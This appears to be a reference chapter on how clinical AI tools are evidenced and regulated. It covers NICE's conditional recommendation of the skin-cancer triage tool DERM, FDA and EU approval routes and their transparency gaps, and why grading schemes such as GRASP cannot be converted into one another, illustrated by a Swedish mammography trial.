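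NICE has used the approach for several kinds of AI. It set a two-year evidence period for four fracture detectors, including BoneView, according to Healthcare Management's *NICE publishes guidance on use of AI*. It set a four-year period for five tools that look for polyps during colonoscopy, according to Healthcare Management's *NICE conditionally recommends AI tools that spot warning signs of bowel cancer*.

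### How DERM got its recommendation

NICE published its early-use guidance on DERM on May 1, 2025. According to NICE's *Committee discussion*, dermatology services in the UK receive 1.2 million referrals a year, about 60% of them for suspected skin cancer, and only 6% of those urgent referrals turn out to be cancer. Software that could safely rule out cancer in some of the other 94% would give dermatologists more time for patients who need them.

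The committee considered two studies that compared DERM with dermatologists. In one, the dermatologists assessed photographs remotely (teledermatology). In the other, they saw patients face to face.

| | DERM | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, remote comparison | 94.0% | 97.0% |
| Specificity, remote comparison | 73.3% | 71.9% |
| Sensitivity, face-to-face comparison | 96.0% | 93.8% |
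| Specificity, face-to-face comparison | 45.0% | 77.4% |

The committee found no evidence that DERM misses more cancers than dermatologists do. But neither study tested whether the two were equivalent, and in the remote comparison DERM's true sensitivity could plausibly have been as low as 84.7%. Based on specificity, DERM appears to clear about as many harmless lesions as teledermatology and far fewer than a face-to-face examination.

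Suppose DERM assesses 1,000 lesions, of which 60 are cancers. With a sensitivity of 95%, it would miss three cancers. It would correctly clear either 689 or 423 of the other 940 lesions, depending on which study's specificity applies. In both cases, over 99% of the lesions it cleared would be free of cancer, but 94% of all the lesions were free of cancer to begin with. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a similar figure from the manufacturer, Skin Analytics, whose own monitoring data suggest that DERM is right 99.5% of the time when it rules out cancer. That figure calls for the same caution. The company's estimate that DERM finds about 98% of skin cancers is more informative about missed cases.

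A human check makes DERM safer but reduces the time it saves. At two NHS trusts, second readers overturned DERM's decision in 40% to 50% of the cases it had marked for discharge. About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway aren't suitable for DERM, for instance because hair covers them or they are on the palms or soles.

The committee's draft guidance had called for more research before the tool was used. After objections, a resolution panel concluded from the committee's findings about benefits, risks and safeguards that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for early decisions and would have recommended use if it had. The change from "more research" to "use now" therefore came from a different view of how much uncertainty the NHS should accept. The committee's lay members had worried about missed cancers and preferred face-to-face assessment.

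### Conditions, deadline and results so far

NICE's *Recommendations* attach several conditions to DERM's use:

- Skin Analytics must confirm that agreements are in place to generate the evidence, and must organise the funding.
- A health professional must review the result for every patient with black or brown skin.
- DERM's accuracy must be subject to regular monitoring.
- NICE checks progress every year and can revise or withdraw the guidance if the company doesn't meet the conditions.

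The evidence period lasts three years, until May 2028. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging* (2025) identifies two gaps that the company must fill before a committee can recommend routine use: DERM's effect on workload, costs and time to diagnosis, and its accuracy in people with black or brown skin. In a March 2026 revision, NICE still described the evidence on both as limited, but it stopped treating a comparison of DERM's accuracy with that of teledermatology as essential. It now describes the evidence on that comparison as good but indirect.

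The main study meant to fill the gaps had no results by August 2026, 15 months into the period, because researchers were still setting it up. According to Southampton Clinical Trials Unit's *REAL-DERM*, the researchers will use the records of at least 200,000 adults to compare up to eight NHS teams that use DERM with up to eight that don't. NHS England commissioned the study, the government is funding it, and the company has no say in how the researchers interpret the results. The teams aren't chosen at random, so differences in staffing or patients could affect the comparison.

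Even this study may be too small to answer the question about skin colour. If 6% of the 100,000 patients in the DERM group have cancer, that is 6,000 cases. Fewer than 0.5% of UK skin cancer diagnoses are in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups, so the DERM group might include fewer than 30 such cases. Even if DERM caught all 30, its true miss rate for these patients could still be as high as 10%. Choosing sites with more diverse populations would help.

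Early findings on workload and waiting times differ. Skin Analytics, in *NHS England South East roll out AI skin cancer checks* (2026), advertises a hospital trust's evaluation in which the technology freed up 62% more dermatologist capacity. Carson, Fleming and colleagues, in *Real-world effectiveness of AI-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times*, examined 24 NHS trusts before and after they introduced AI triage for skin lesions. They found no consistent fall in the share of patients waiting more than 28 days for a diagnosis, with some trusts improving and others getting worse. Both findings could be right, since a trust may use the time it saves on other patients, or the delay may be at a later stage such as biopsy.

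The NHS is expanding its use of DERM in the meantime. Stanciuc reports that 25 trusts in England were already using it by October 2026, when Skin Analytics announced a three-year rollout to all 18 trusts in the South East region. The rollout will continue for more than a year after the evidence period ends. NICE advises buyers to allow for a possible change in its recommendation when they negotiate contracts. A trust that doesn't could end up paying for a tool that NICE no longer recommends.

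Germany has a stricter timetable for health apps that patients use themselves. Under a 2019 law, the federal device regulator can provisionally list an app that has a CE mark and promising early data but no proof of benefit. The company normally has 12 months to prove a benefit, with a possible extension of up to 12 more. During that time doctors can prescribe the app and public health insurers must pay for it, whereas NHS trusts are free to decline DERM. If the company fails to prove a benefit, the regulator removes the app from the list and insurers no longer have to pay for it.

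## The evidence regulators require before sale

NICE considers a product for early use only if it already has regulatory approval. The evidence behind that approval can range from a laboratory comparison with an older product to a clinical trial. In the United States, the evidence required depends mainly on how risky the device is and whether something similar is already on sale.

### Three routes to the US market

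| Route | Devices it is for | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Devices similar to one already legally on sale | Substantial equivalence to the older device, known as the predicate |
| De Novo | New types of device with low or moderate risk | That the device itself is safe and effective |
| Premarket approval (PMA) | Mostly high-risk devices (class III) | That the device is safe and effective, using clinical evidence |

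To be substantially equivalent, a new device must have the same intended use as its predicate and be as safe and effective. Differences in technology must not raise new kinds of safety question. Nearly all AI devices take this route, known as 510(k). Of the 691 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by July 2023, 668 came through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and 3 through premarket approval (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*).

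A 510(k) submission doesn't have to include any clinical testing. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* (Lee, Jay and colleagues, 2026) covers 70 AI devices, most of them for planning operations or spotting fractures. Companies tested 48 of the devices on existing patient data and only 6 in a prospective trial. For the other 16, they reported no clinical testing and relied on bench tests and similarity to the predicate. Practice seems to be improving, since the share with no clinical testing fell from an average of 62% in 2017–2019 to under 20% in 2022–2024. Four of the 16 came through a shortened review for changes to a company's own device, where repeating earlier tests might add little.

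Small losses can add up when companies compare each new device only with the one before it. Suppose the original fracture detector finds 90% of fractures, and reviewers accept each successor if its detection rate is no more than two percentage points below its predicate's. The fifth successor could find only 80% of fractures, even though every successor passed its comparison.

Later devices can also inherit gaps in evidence. If nobody measured whether the original detector helped patients, showing that a successor is equally accurate doesn't establish that it helps them. Lin and colleagues cite research which found that a third of the AI devices cleared through 510(k) originated from devices without AI. Such predicates are a poor guide to errors typical of AI, such as bad results in patients unlike those in the training data. A De Novo device can also become a predicate, so one company's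 clinical study may help competitors that never ran one.

### What the public can see about 691 devices

FDA reviewers see a company's whole submission, but hospitals usually see only a public summary. Lin and colleagues recorded what the summaries for all 691 devices contained.

| Information in the public summary | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Study design | 368 | 53.3% |
| Sample size | 323 | 46.7% |
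| Whether the data were retrospective or prospective | 305 | 44.1% |
| Sensitivity | 166 | 24.0% |
| Number of study sites | 127 | 18.4% |
| Check for differences between groups, such as men and women | 60 | 8.7% |
| Demographic characteristics of the participants | 31 | 4.5% |
| Patient outcomes | 3 | 0.4% |

Of the 368 devices with a stated study design, 149 had a comparative study, 95 a cross-sectional study, 63 a case-control study, 55 a cohort study and only 6 a randomised trial. Case-control studies can make a diagnostic tool look more accurate than it is, because researchers choose people with and without the condition in advance and may leave out the doubtful cases. Among devices whose summary gave the timing of data collection, 83% had only retrospective data.

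Sample sizes ranged from 5 to 374,160, with a median of 300. If 30 of 300 participants had the condition and the tool found 27 of them, its measured sensitivity would be 90%, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 98%. The sample would be far too small to show whether the tool worked equally well in different groups, such as older women and younger men. Of the 31 devices with demographic information, 13 were studied in populations where racial or ethnic minorities made up less than a fifth of participants.

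Reporting has improved in some ways. The share of summaries that included checks for differences between groups rose from 2.5% before 2021 to 19.3% from 2021 onwards. But the share of devices with a peer-reviewed paper fell from 43.7% to 31.9%, perhaps because researchers had less time to study the newer ones.

A public summary may omit evidence that the company submitted to the FDA, such as a careful analysis by age and sex. A hospital has no way to tell whether the company left out such an analysis or nobody did one.

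### The census of 1,357 devices

In their census of AI devices, Lunde and five co-authors approached the evidence from another direction. They combined the FDA's list of AI devices with a catalogue from the American College of Radiology, removed duplicates and ended up with 1,357 devices authorised by December 5, 2025. They then searched in three steps:

1. An automated search of PubMed, a database of medical papers, combined the names of devices and manufacturers with terms such as "mortality" and "readmission".
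2. A program collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summary pages.
3. A further PubMed search used those numbers to find papers from the trials.

Of the 34 devices linked to registered trials, 12 had results on the trial register and 12 had a peer-reviewed paper. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main outcome was accuracy or another indirect measure. Three measured effects on the process of care, such as efficiency, and three measured patient-centred outcomes. Companies sponsored 32 of the trials, and 25 had 500 participants or fewer. Radiology accounted for 1,059 devices in the full set but only 3 of the trials.

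The figure of 34 may be inaccurate. Lunde and colleagues describe the trials as prospective, but their own table classes four as retrospective. They included only trials that companies had registered in advance, which may explain why they used the word. Their method could also have missed trials that began after a device went on sale, since a summary written for the original clearance wouldn't include their registration numbers. It may also have missed some De Novo and PMA devices, which have separate documents and are the most likely to have had a clinical trial. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't get the full text of every summary.

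The amount of evidence found depends heavily on the search method. Lin and colleagues found peer-reviewed research on 272 of their 691 devices and prospective data for 53, which is more than the census found in a group nearly twice as large. Researchers rarely register accuracy studies, most of which use existing data. The census is therefore a good measure of how seldom companies register trials, but it undercounts the devices that have been studied.

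The finding about patient outcomes is more reliable. Lin and colleagues also found only three devices evaluated on patient outcomes, even though they counted changes in vital signs, which the census excluded unless they were linked to clinical events. If the census had missed nine out of every ten such evaluations, the true number would be 30, or 2.2% of the devices. But Lunde and colleagues counted evaluations without assessing their results, so the three trials may not have found any benefit. They also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so the problem may be just as bad for other medical equipment. They propose a three-phase plan of studies before and after clearance.

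### Certification in Europe

To get a CE mark for most medical software, a company submits technical documents and a clinical evaluation to a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. The law doesn't require the company to publish most of the clinical evidence. The main exception is for class III and implantable devices, which need a public summary of safety and clinical performance.

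*A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the public could find out about 14 radiology products in class IIb, the EU's second-highest risk class. It looked for answers to 55 questions about each product's purpose, development, testing, ethics and limitations. The median score was 29.1% of the available points, and scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%. Ten products had public performance results, but only four had any public information on which demographic groups they might not suit. Four of the 14 were in the EU's device database, and none of those entries documented how the company had developed or tested the product.

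The scores probably understate what a determined buyer could learn. Fehr and colleagues spent no more than ten minutes on each company's website and counted only papers with a co-author from the company, which excluded independent studies. The data are from January 2023, and the database may be more complete now. Even so, a buyer shouldn't have to piece together the evidence from press releases and papers when a notified body already has it in one file.

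The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, will add duties. It treats many AI medical devices as high-risk systems, whose makers must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The EU postponed these requirements in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also confirms that the amendments are in force. The requirements now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2, 2027 and to those embedded in products from August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation, so medical devices have the later date.

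Companies will probably have to comply with both the AI Act and medical device law. In a May 2026 analysis on Mondaq, lawyers noted that the provisional deal fully exempted machinery, but not medical devices, from direct application of the AI Act. This could still change. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape* describes the plan as removing AI devices from the high-risk rules unless the Commission later brings them back. The plan was still a proposal in mid-2026, so a company designing a product for 2028 can't be certain which requirements it will face.

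### Software that needs no FDA review

Some clinical software reaches US hospitals without going through any of the three routes because it uses ordinary medical information, leaves the decision to a health professional and lets them check the basis for its suggestions. Software that processes medical images doesn't qualify. Software that processes signals from laboratory tests or patterns from monitoring equipment doesn't qualify either under the current guidance of January 29 (FDA, 2026).

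Small differences can put a tool on one side of the line or the other, as some of the FDA's examples show.

| The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device law | The FDA intends to regulate the tool as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart and circulation problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours |
| Suggests a diagnosis based on a radiologist's findings | Analyses the scan to produce the findings |
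| Estimates the risk of death within a year of a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide urgent care |

The tools in the left-hand column can give a single recommendation. Under the 2022 guidance, software had to offer more than one to avoid regulation (Cooley). The FDA dropped that condition on January 6, 2026 and relaxed its position on risk scores. It did not ask for public comment first, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. The January 29 version made only a minor correction. Because the FDA is choosing not to enforce the law against these tools, it could reverse this policy without a new act of Congress.

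The invented infection alert from earlier would be a device, since the FDA includes software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm. A version of MEWS that ran automatically on hourly readings would probably be one too. Software that calculated a LACE score at discharge might well not need review, although the FDA regulates tools that predict heart failure admissions from daily readings.

None of these distinctions depends on how accurate the tool is. The FDA gives the example of software, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It is still regulated as a device because doctors can't see what information it used, whether the test data were independent or what influenced its suggestions. A less accurate tool could be exempt if it gave doctors that information. The FDA recommends that developers of exempt software describe their validation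 studies to users, but it doesn't check those studies before the software goes on sale. Clinicians have to check them instead, and they may not have the time or training.

The January 29 text of the guidance still lists the FDA's document on the clinical evaluation of software as an existing policy, although the agency had withdrawn that document three weeks earlier.

### Approving updates in advance

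FDA clearance covers a device as the company described it, and a significant change normally needs a new submission. This is awkward for software that a company wants to retrain every few months. A predetermined change control plan sets out the changes the company expects to make, how it will test them and what results would justify releasing them. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the company can then make those changes without a new submission. The first such plans appeared in 2020, before Congress had expressly authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

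For example, a company might plan to retrain a fracture detector twice a year on X-rays from new hospitals, and to release each version only if it finds at least 90% of the fractures in a fixed set of test images. If the company later wanted the software to detect bone tumours too, it would need a new submission. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get clearance, compares the process to writing software against a set of tests, except that "you're getting your tests pre-approved".

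Such a plan addresses how much a tool can change before the old evidence stops counting, a question GRASP leaves open. But the answer depends on how good the tests are. If the company uses the same images every time, it may gradually tune the software to them, and the score will rise without any improvement for new patients. Testing only accuracy also won't show whether doctors respond differently to the new version.

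### The FDA's consultation on generative AI

Fixed tests suit a fracture detector better than a language-model assistant, which can be asked almost anything and may answer the same question differently each time. In its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA asks for advice on how to evaluate such products before sale and monitor them afterwards.

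The FDA suggests judging risk on two scales: how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Independence ranges from providing information, to telling someone what to do, to taking action with or without supervision. Innolitics gives some of the agency's examples. Advice on using hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain is high-risk, even though both only provide information. An instruction is still an instruction if it includes "talk to your doctor". Software that sent everyone to hospital would also count as harmful.

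The amount of testing would depend on the risk, as in NICE's tiers. The first part would be benchmarking, in which the company tests the finished product outside patient care. The FDA lists ten areas of competence, including recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses and performing equally well for people with different dialects. The second part would be clinical confirmation, for which the FDA describes five methods, roughly in order of rigour:

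1. testing on data from past patients
2. silent-mode evaluation, which the FDA calls shadow deployment
3. conversations with actors trained to play patients
4. review of the software's output on real cases by clinicians
5. a prospective study, which may be randomised.

The FDA says not every device would need a prospective study, so a product could reach the market on evidence that would place it no higher than GRASP's phase C.

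An exam may reveal less about a language model than about a doctor, though neither is tested on every case that might come up. Exam questions are new to the doctor, but a language model may have seen a public benchmark during training, a problem that the FDA acknowledges. Newly qualified doctors also work under supervision for years after their exams. For questions with no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the software with a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". Software that matches such a clinician would be valuable to patients who have no doctor available. It would be less useful in a hospital that already has good doctors, where what matters is how much the software adds.

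The most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy whose clients would benefit, supports the change. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company. This argument is somewhat persuasive for software that keeps changing. But monitoring finds problems only after patients have been exposed to them, and someone must then have the power to act. FDA Law Blog notes that the monitoring proposals may require new legal authority, and that the FDA has offered this kind of trade before but been reluctant to make it in practice.

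Covington points out that the FDA hasn't said how much evidence each level of risk would require, how the two scales relate to the existing device classes, or which generative AI functions are devices. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that many products run on another company's model, which that company may update. The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect such changes and suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information for manufacturers to cite in their submissions.

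The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two scales but wants the FDA to refine them and to leave out software that isn't legally a device (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). Some legal experts doubt the FDA's authority over devices that could do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. The FDA still had to develop its policy on November 3, when *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported on the comments. Covington expects that formal guidance could take months or years.

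Companies can use the existing regulatory routes in the meantime. In December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics describes it as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, which is much easier to test than an assistant that generates its own recommendations.

### Approval and grading compared

| | Regulatory approval | Evidence grade |
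|---|---|---|
| Legal force | A company can't legally sell a device without the authorisation that its type requires | None, unless a law, buyer or funder adopts the grade |
| Penalties | Authorities can stop sales and take the company to court | A low grade may put buyers off |
| Confidential data | Reviewers can see unpublished studies | Graders normally see only published ones |
| Duty to report harm | Manufacturers must report serious incidents | Nobody has to tell the grader |
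| Version covered | The authorised version and any permitted changes | Whichever versions researchers studied |
| Publicity | Patchy summaries in the US, and often less in the EU | A GRASP report lists the studies and the reasons for the grade |
| Benefit to patients | Often indirect, since 510(k) requires only equivalence | The highest grades require a measured effect on care, though it may be on efficiency |

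A regulator's access to confidential data is an advantage. If a company ran three accuracy studies and published only the best, a GRASP grader would see only that one, while a regulator could ask for all three. But outsiders can check a grader's reasoning and point out mistakes, which they can't do for a regulator's decision if the studies behind it are secret.

Grades and clearances also respond differently to new evidence that a device is ineffective or harmful. Suppose a cleared alert has an A2 grade, and a large randomised trial then finds that it doesn't help patients. A grader who updated the report would have to count the trial and might lower the grade, but the clearance would normally stand because the alert would still be equivalent to its predicate. If the alert began to injure patients, the manufacturer would have to tell the regulator, which could act within days, while the grader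 might have to wait for a published study.

Neither system guarantees good evidence on the version a hospital is about to buy. The published trials may all have tested version 1, while the company now sells version 4. The regulator may have a file on version 4, but it could consist of bench tests and a comparison with version 3. Before relying on the trials or the file, a hospital should ask the company which version each study tested and what has changed since.

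## The same evidence under different schemes

A hospital comparing products may find a GRASP grade for one, an efficacy level for another and only an FDA clearance for a third. Two worked cases, a very large randomised trial and a hypothetical image reader with a single study behind it, show why a table for converting between them would mislead. The placements are this reference's own, based on each scheme's published definitions, and another grader could reasonably disagree with some of them.

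### The Swedish mammography trial

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI could safely take over some of that work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

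The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and that were diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The researchers would accept AI support as no worse than double reading if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
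| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the true effect could plausibly range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore narrowly met its 20% limit but did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity rose by a statistically significant amount (P = 0.031). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists also had 44% less reading to do.

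Sensitivity here means the share of all known cancers, screen-detected and interval, that radiologists found at screening. The published figures imply that they found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the group without AI (93), its sensitivity would have been 78.4%. So about two-thirds of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening, and a third from fewer interval cancers.

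In total, the AI group had about 420 known cancers and the other group about 355, although random assignment should have made the groups similar. Some of the difference may be chance. The rest must be either cancers that would otherwise have been found later, for which early treatment may help, or cancers that would never have caused trouble, for which treatment does only harm. Lund University says most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which is fairly encouraging. But the trial did not measure whether the women lived longer or better.

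### Placing the trial

**GRASP: A1.** The trial is a randomised experiment inside a working screening programme, and a large fall in workload counts as an impact on efficiency. An A1 is also more consistent with the grade given to the Ottawa knee rule, which was based on studies that likewise measured what happened when hospitals introduced the tool, although a strict grader might object that the screening software was not yet in routine use.

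The grade also depends on which result the grader looks at. Khalifa and colleagues tell graders to follow the researchers' conclusions, and Gommers and colleagues call the outcomes "consistently favourable". A grader who considered only interval cancers would have to call the result equivocal, which counts against a tool under GRASP. With no other study of impact, the software would then lose its A1 grade.

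**Efficacy hierarchy (level 4).** Radiologists' accuracy with and without AI is level 3 evidence. An earlier analysis of the trial also compared how often radiologists called women back for more tests, which is level 4 evidence because it measures an effect on follow-up examinations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports recall rates of 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it. The difference is small, but the hierarchy does not require a minimum effect size.

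Interval cancers make more sense as a measure of what screening missed than as a health outcome. A reviewer could argue for level 5 because an interval cancer is an illness, but if a cancer diagnosis counts as a bad outcome, the AI group did worse, since it had more diagnoses overall. The trial can't reach level 6 without an economic analysis. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said that cost-effectiveness and later screening rounds still needed study, according to Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*.

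The evidence seems to fit **stage 6 of the urology ladder**. Liegertová and colleagues designed their stages for urology, but the definitions work for other fields. Stage 6 accepts evidence on services if it is strong enough to support decisions about routine use. A 44% cut in reading, with no loss of specificity and no sign of more missed cancers, seems to meet that standard, and many Swedish regions have already begun to adopt AI support. A reviewer who wanted results on survival or costs first would choose stage 5.

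On the neurosurgery ladder, the trial belongs at T4 because it is a study of impact. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the software, Transpara, has both FDA approval and a CE mark. Regulatory clearance is enough for T5, so Transpara would be at the top of this ladder even without the trial.

**NICE's framework** puts the software in tier C, "drive", because it helps radiologists to triage and diagnose, and a radiologist still reads every mammogram. The trial doesn't affect this placement, which depends on the software's purpose, but it can help the company meet NICE's standards. It probably meets standard 14, on effectiveness, because it is a high-quality study that shows better accuracy. An evaluator would still have to judge whether Swedish screening, which invites women aged 40 to 74, is similar enough to the UK's.

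The trial of 106,000 Swedish women doesn't meet standard 15, because NICE asks for evidence of a successful pilot in the UK. The pilot is supposed to show that the software fits into British services, which a Swedish trial can't do. A favourable statement from one British pilot site could help to meet the standard.

The trial therefore ranks at or near the top of schemes that accept better service as a final goal. It falls short in schemes that require an outcome patients experience, because its main outcome measures what screening missed.

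### An image reader with one study

Suppose a company builds software that marks possible lung nodules on chest X-rays for a radiologist to check. The company tests it once, on 1,000 old X-rays from a hospital not involved in its development, and the software finds 90% of the nodules. The company publishes the result, and the FDA clears the software through the 510(k) route.

| Scheme | Mammography trial | Invented reader |
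|---|---|---|
| GRASP | A1 | C2 |
| Efficacy hierarchy (1 to 6) | Level 4 | Level 2 |
| Urology ladder (1 to 6) | Stage 6 | Stage 3 |
| Neurosurgery ladder (T0 to T5), study only | T4 | T1 |
| Neurosurgery ladder, counting clearance | T5 | T5 |
| NICE tier and group | C, drive | C, drive |
| NICE standard 14 | Probably met | Possibly met |
| NICE standard 15 | Not met without a UK pilot | Not met without a UK pilot |
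| Main outcome is patient-centred | No | No |

The software gets C2 because it has one external dataset, and level 2 because the study measured it working alone. External validation puts it at stage 3 on the urology ladder and T1 on the neurosurgery ladder, where its clearance then raises it to T5. It might meet NICE's standard 14 if the study was good enough, although NICE could also want research linking the detection of such nodules to patient outcomes.

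Four rows do not distinguish between the two products, although one has a randomised trial and the other a single test on old images. Someone who knew only that both were at T5, or both in tier C, could not tell which had the better evidence.

Even within one review, two scales can give very different impressions. Besides using their ladder, Ghimire and colleagues sorted studies into four groups by design and validation. The top group is for prospective or trial data with external validation, or validation on later patients. The reader would be on the top rung of the ladder, but its study would be in the second group, which is for retrospective data with external validation.

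Nor can a buyer convert the scores by treating each as a fraction of the maximum. Suppose the company runs one more study of the reader. The effect on its placements depends on which study it chooses:

| Additional study | GRASP | Efficacy level | Urology stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old X-rays from a second outside hospital | C2 to C1 | Stays at 2 | Stays at 3 |
| Silent-mode evaluation at a second outside hospital | C2 to C1 | Stays at 2 | 3 to 4 |
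| Radiologists read old X-rays better with the software than without it | Stays at C2, or rises to phase B | 2 to 3 | 3 to 5 |

A C1 tool could therefore be at stage 3 or 4, and a stage 5 tool could have a lower GRASP grade than a stage 3 tool. GRASP also has no obvious place for the reader study in the last row. One grader might treat it as evidence of potential effect, and another as more evidence of accuracy.

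If the company had sent its study to the FDA without publishing it, the tool would still be at T5, but readers would have no evidence for placing it on GRASP or the efficacy hierarchy.

### Why two headline counts differ so widely

The US census found that only 0.2% of authorised AI devices had been evaluated on patient-centred outcomes. In Europe, 31% of radiology products had evidence at levels 3 to 6, which reviewers often describe as evidence of clinical impact. The two figures are far apart, but they measure different things.

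| | US census | European count |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | A trial whose main outcome is patient-centred | Any paper on radiologists' diagnoses, treatment, patients or costs |
| Where the researchers looked | Trial numbers in FDA summaries, and PubMed | PubMed, company websites and a product register |
| Products | 1,357 AI devices in all specialties | 173 image-analysis products for radiology |
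| End date | December 2025 | March 2023 |

How a scheme defines outcomes can, on its own, change how many products qualify as having outcome evidence. In the lung-nodule review by Antonissen and colleagues, half of the 16 products had evidence at level 3 or above, but none had evidence on patient outcomes.

The US definition is also narrower because Lunde and colleagues classified each trial by its main outcome, whereas a European paper could count for every level it addressed. A trial that measured deaths only as a secondary outcome would therefore not count under the US definition.

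However, a looser definition would not close the gap. Counting all 34 of the census's registered trials, whatever they measured, would have raised the US figure only to 2.5%.

**Search method.** Most of the remaining difference probably comes from where the researchers looked. The US search for registered trials would miss much of the evidence that puts European products at level 3. It found papers for only 0.9% of devices. Lin and colleagues' broader search, which covered a similar period to the European one, found them for 39%, much closer to the European figure of 66%.

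The mammography trial is an example, since it is almost certainly not among the 34 trials in Lunde and colleagues' census. They list none of the 34 as taking place in a single country outside the United States, though the location of one is unknown. The mammography trial was left out even though its researchers registered it on the US register that the census used, its software is sold in the United States, and Lunde and colleagues cite an early report from it as background. The reason is probably that they looked for registration numbers in 510(k) summaries, where a company has little reason to list a Swedish academic trial. Including it would have raised the number of trials to 35, but probably not the number with patient-centred outcomes.

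Differences between the European and US markets seem to matter less. Of the 100 European products that van Leeuwen and colleagues counted in 2020, 51 also had FDA clearance, so many products are sold in both markets with the same supporting studies. The mix of specialties doesn't explain the gap. The census linked trials to only 0.3% of radiology devices, compared with 9.5% of cardiovascular ones, so restricting it to radiology would widen the gap.

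The choice of products may explain a little of the difference. The European review covered only image-analysis software that works with any manufacturer's equipment, and it excluded discontinued products. The US census included every AI device on the FDA's list, and some of those may do jobs for which hardly anyone would run a reader study, let alone a trial.

**Date.** The US count is almost three years more recent, so researchers should have had more time to publish. But the US market has also grown fast, and new products tend to have less evidence. In Europe, the number of new products fell from 44 in 2020 to 4 in 2022, according to Antonissen and colleagues, so most of the products in their count had been on sale for some time. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

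The end date excluded the mammography trial from the European count, so one of the largest trials of medical AI is missing from both figures, for unrelated reasons.

### What a conversion would have to record

A usable conversion between schemes would start from the studies, because the grades leave out too much. For example, an A1 grade can refer to the Ottawa knee rule's non-randomised studies or to a randomised trial of 106,000 women. Recording six facts about each study would preserve most of what the grades leave out.

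| Fact | Mammography trial | Invented reader |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomised non-inferiority trial, 105,934 women | Retrospective accuracy study, 1,000 X-rays |
| Outcome | Interval cancers; also sensitivity, specificity and workload | Sensitivity and specificity |
| Setting | Swedish population screening | One outside hospital |
| Independence | Charitable and public funding; authors' ties to the company need checking | Company ran the study |
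| Product version | Transpara; version number needed | Version 1, though the company now sells version 3 |
| Direction | Better sensitivity, interval cancers no worse | Favourable |

A study's design, outcome and setting are enough for a first attempt at placing it on GRASP, the efficacy hierarchy or the urology ladder. The neurosurgery ladder requires the product's regulatory status, and NICE requires its intended purpose. These are facts about the product, so they belong in the same record as the study's description but separate from it.

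A study's independence from the company selling the product rarely affects its evidence level. The European radiology reviewers checked each paper's authors, funding and disclosures, but a company's own study could earn the same level as an independent one. The software version is even easier to overlook. The mammography trial's abstract doesn't include the software's name or version, so a buyer who read only the abstract couldn't tell whether the results applied to the product being sold.

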